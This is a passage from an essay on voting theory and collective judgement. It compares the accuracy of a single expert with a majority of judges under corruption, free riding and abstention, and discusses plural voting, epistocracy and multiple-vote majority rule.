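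The comparison changes if dishonesty is common in the profession. Suppose each judge independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt and voting for the copy. The expert is then right 81% of the time. Each of the others is right only 54% of the time, and their majority is right 69.7% of the time.

| Situation | Expert | Majority of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| The dealer controls one judge | 0% | 87.0% |
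| Each judge is independently corrupt with probability 0.1 | 81.0% | 69.7% |
| All the judges are corrupt together with probability 0.1 | 81.0% | 81.3% |

The larger group loses more accuracy in the third case because it contains about four corrupt judges on average, and because each member's edge was small to begin with. Corruption reduces the expert's edge from 0.4 to 0.31, but each moderate judge's from 0.1 to 0.04. Even a corruption rate of 1% puts the expert slightly ahead, at 89.1% against 88.9%. The museum could make up for a rate of 10% by asking about 120 judges instead of 41, but only if they became corrupt independently. If the dealer influences whoever appoints the judges, as in the last row, extra judges barely improve accuracy.

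A museum should therefore prefer the group if the risk is a single targeted bribe, and the expert if one in ten judges in its city can be bribed.

### Why bother to study?

A judge who is rarely pivotal also has little reason to work hard. Suppose studying a pair of paintings takes £10 worth of effort and raises a judge's accuracy from 50% to 60%, and a correct decision is worth £1,000 to every judge. Studying is then worth £100 to someone who decides alone. But if 40 colleagues are already studying, one more judge changes the outcome so seldom that studying is worth only £5.54 to that judge. Although it is worth about £227 to the 41 judges together, each would rather leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding.

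Not everybody stops, because a judge is pivotal more often when the others are guessing. With these figures, a split of 22 judges studying and 19 guessing is stable. Each of the 22 would lose £10.07 by stopping, while a 23rd would gain only £9.85 by starting. The majority is then right about 76% of the time, compared with 90.3% if everyone studied. The museum would do better with only 23 judges, because each would be pivotal often enough to make studying worthwhile. Their majority would be right 83.6% of the time.

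Koriyama and Szentes are more optimistic about oversized committees, but in their model guesses do no harm, because the committee makes the best decision it can from the evidence its members have gathered at a fixed cost. Up to a certain committee size, every member gathers evidence. In larger committees, some members always gather it, others may do so with some probability, and the rest rely on their colleagues. In one example with a population of 100, everyone gathers evidence in committees of up to 11, and the best size is 12. By their theorem, any larger committee does better than a committee of ten, even in the worst equilibrium. They conclude that when the best size is unclear, it may be wise to make the committee as large as possible.

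The theorem requires each further piece of evidence to be worth less than the one before, with the proportional drop shrinking each time. Measurements with normally distributed errors can meet this condition, but bare verdicts of equal reliability do not. If one judge has given a verdict, a second equally reliable verdict either agrees with it or cancels it, so it never improves the decision. As Koriyama and Szentes point out, a judge who knows that exactly one colleague has studied the case therefore has no reason to study it too, even if studying is free. In the museum, if everyone who had not studied abstained, it would be stable for 23 judges to study, but also for only one.

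Their result is therefore more encouraging for committees whose members tell each other how strong their evidence is than for committees that only count votes. The fixed effort needed to study at all also matters. They cite Martinelli's earlier finding that if a little study takes almost no effort, each member of a large committee studies only a little, but the committee is still almost always right.

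### Voting against one's own opinion, or not at all

When the museum gave its expert two colleagues who were each right 60% of the time, and gave all three equal votes, accuracy fell from 90% to 79.2%. The colleagues could restore it to 90% by agreeing that one always votes for the left-hand painting and the other for the right-hand one. Their votes then cancel, and the expert decides. One of the two may be voting against his or her own opinion, but both want the museum to be right.

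Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, show why such a change may require an agreement between members. In their example, one member is always right and two are right two thirds of the time. If all three vote sincerely, the majority is right 8/9 of the time. If one of the weaker members switches to a fixed vote, this falls to 5/6, so neither has a reason to switch alone. If both switch to opposite fixed votes, the group is always right. They also prove that when votes are optimally weighted, no member can improve the result by voting insincerely. Insincere voting lets weaker members make up for weights that the rule doesn't provide.

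Abstaining is simpler and can have the same effect as a smaller weight. When a member who votes sincerely changes her mind, the margin moves by two votes, because one painting loses a vote and the other gains one. If she instead votes for the left-hand painting when she favours it and otherwise abstains, changing her mind moves the margin by only one. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich therefore find that abstention is likely to help most when the best weights for some members are half as large as for the others.

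In McMurray's election model, voters know how competent they are, and the least competent should abstain. Competent voters are more likely to put the better option one vote ahead than one vote behind. A correct vote matters only if the options are tied or the better one is one vote behind, while a mistaken vote matters only if they are tied or the better one is one vote ahead. A mistaken vote is therefore more likely to be pivotal. Someone who is only slightly better than a coin toss does more harm than good by voting, even though they have a little real evidence.

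In a very large electorate, McMurray's condition for voting is simplest to state in odds. A citizen should vote if their odds of being right exceed the square root of the average voter's odds. In log-odds terms, the citizen's weight must be more than half the average voter's. If competences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the cutoff is 0.707, and about 59% of citizens vote. Those voters have an average competence of 0.854, or odds of 5.8, and the square root of 5.8 is 2.4, which matches the odds at the cutoff.

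This threshold is lower than the average competence of all citizens, 0.75, so some people who know less than average should still vote, even alongside people who are almost never wrong. The threshold does not approach 1 as the electorate grows, because the random variation in the better option's lead grows along with its expected lead. The chance that the better option is one vote behind therefore never becomes negligible compared with the chance that it is one vote ahead. Even if a fifth of citizens were infallible and competence among the rest were spread evenly, half of the rest should vote.

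McMurray proves that the turnout with the highest chance of a correct result is also an equilibrium. If people already behave this way, making everybody vote lowers accuracy, and so does discouraging moderately informed people from voting. The gain over universal voting is small in a very large electorate, where a majority would almost certainly be right anyway. The gain also depends on people knowing how accurate their own judgement is. Overconfident citizens would vote when they should abstain, and in the medical studies confidence was sometimes unrelated to accuracy.

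### More votes for the competent

If less competent people do not abstain by themselves, a state could give them fewer votes or none. The best-known proposal for fewer votes is in *Considerations on Representative Government*, where the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that everyone should have a voice but not an equal one. When two business partners disagree, he says, the opinion of the wiser one is worth more. Since nobody can reliably tell which of two individuals is wiser, he suggests allocating votes by group. University graduates and members of the learned professions would have two or more votes, as would foremen, bankers and others who had done demanding work successfully for perhaps three years. Anyone, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. He rejects property as a test except as a stopgap, because wealth depends so much on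 luck.

Mill's proposal resembles log-odds weighting, but he adds that the privileged voters must never be able to outvote everybody else, because they would then pass laws in their own interest. Log-odds weights would let an expert with accuracy 0.9 outvote five colleagues who each have accuracy 0.6, which Mill's limit would forbid. Apart from any concern about accuracy, Mill also thinks equal votes teach citizens that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge.

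The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further and would take the vote away from incompetent citizens. His argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* starts from juries. It would be wrong to enforce a verdict if the jurors had ignored the evidence or convicted a man because of his religion, even if they had decided every other case well. Elections also impose serious decisions on people by force, so, he argues, citizens have a right to competent voters, and a qualifying exam might exclude the worst ones.

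One reply is that a group can be competent even if its members are not very competent. Brennan answers that the mathematical models behind this reply do not fit real democracies. He cites research suggesting that voters make systematic mistakes, for example about economics. If voters do share errors, a larger electorate won't remove them. That is evidence against relying on the number of voters, but it does not show that the people who pass an exam are free of shared errors of their own.

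According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), most theorists think two objections defeat epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The first is that people can reasonably disagree about who is competent, and the second is that the competent may be biased. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund develops the second objection against Mill. He grants that a well-educated population would govern itself better, but denies that the educated part of a population would necessarily govern better than the whole. If the educated are mostly rich or mostly white, their biases could outweigh their knowledge. The state could correct for this by choosing a sample of educated people with the right mix of race, class and gender, but they might still share a bias that no survey can detect or that nobody has thought of.

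Estlund needs only a reasonable suspicion of such a bias, not proof, because he assumes that a state may distribute power only on grounds that no reasonable citizen could reject. The history of literacy tests in the American South makes the suspicion reasonable. His argument is therefore hard to refute, but he acknowledges that it also rules out defending extra influence for rural voters, or for victims of injustice, by appealing to their special insight. He doesn't claim to have shown that votes should be equal.

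Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that a voter exam would be unjust in Estlund's sense, and replies that voting ages are unjust in the same way. Some seventeen-year-olds are more competent than many adults, and adults may share biases against the young, yet most people tolerate voting ages. He thinks a good exam would be no worse than a voting age, and much less unjust than letting incompetent people rule. He concedes that a governing party could use the exam to exclude its opponents, and that interest groups might fight to control the agency that runs it, so he suggests trying it first in a single American state with little corruption. These risks are serious, because whoever captures the exam can influence every later election without bribing voters.

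Brennan's later paper, *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, replies that some forms of epistocracy avoid the problem of bias, and that the objection to the other forms rests on doubtful empirical assumptions. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, think this reply underestimates the objection. They compare an exam with statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher risk than people who don't, because statins are mostly taken by people at high risk. In the same way, political knowledge may improve everyone's judgement even if the people who acquire it are worse judges than the rest.

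Suppose that studying politics raises anybody's accuracy by ten percentage points, but only committed partisans study it. If partisans would be right 50% of the time without studying and everyone else 65%, the exam would select people who are right 60% of the time and exclude people who are right 65%. The bias need not involve selfishness or prejudice. Members of a disadvantaged group might fail the exam more often but support the better party, simply because more of them work in unionised jobs and that party has old ties to the unions.

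Ingham and Wiens conclude only that there is no good reason to expect the exam to help, not that universal suffrage is more accurate. The museum can answer this kind of doubt by testing its judges on pairs whose answers it knows. Voters can't be tested this way, because people disagree about which party was the right choice even long after an election.

### Letting voters choose where to use their votes

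Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, propose a way to use differences in competence without anyone deciding who is competent. If a group has five issues to settle, each person gets five votes and may put several of them on one issue. People who want the group to be right will concentrate their votes on the issues they understand best.

Bradley and Thompson simulated this with a group whose members are good at some issues and bad at others. On each issue, a fifth of the group is right 88% of the time, and the other fifths 72%, 51%, 30% and 14%. The table shows how often the group decides an issue correctly. In the second row, members spread their votes roughly in proportion to their accuracy on each issue. In the third, they use the log-odds formula and ignore issues on which they are worse than chance.

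| Rule | 5 people | 15 people | 105 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, one vote per issue | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Five votes each, in proportion to accuracy | 81% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Five votes each, by log-odds | 87% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Majority of the most competent fifth | 88% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| Log-odds weights set from outside | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |

With 15 people, giving everyone the same number of votes lowers accuracy by as little as two percentage points compared with the best weights, as the third row shows. Participation in that row isn't quite equal, though, because someone who was worse than chance on every issue would not vote at all. Keeping everyone involved, as in the second row, lowers accuracy by nine points.

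These gains are large mainly because two fifths of the group are usually wrong on each issue. With five people, accuracy would rise from 52% to 80% if those two fifths abstained, and concentrating the remaining votes would add only seven more points. If every member were better than chance, the proposal would raise accuracy much less.

Bradley and Thompson consider the objection that people who want the truth and know their own abilities would tell each other how accurate they are and adopt log-odds weights. They reply that people may know which subjects they are best at without knowing how they compare with others. A judge may know that she is better at portraits than at landscapes, which is enough to decide where to put her votes, but log-odds weights require knowing everyone's accuracy on a common scale. If people misjudge which subjects they are best at, however, the proposal can do worse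 than simple majority rule.

It also assumes that voters want the right answer, and a small group can capture it more easily than simple majority rule. Suppose 41 people each have five votes to use across five issues, and seven of them put all their votes on one issue. If the other 34 oppose them but spread their votes evenly, the seven win that issue by 35 votes to 34. With one vote per person on each issue, the seven would need 14 more people on their side to win.
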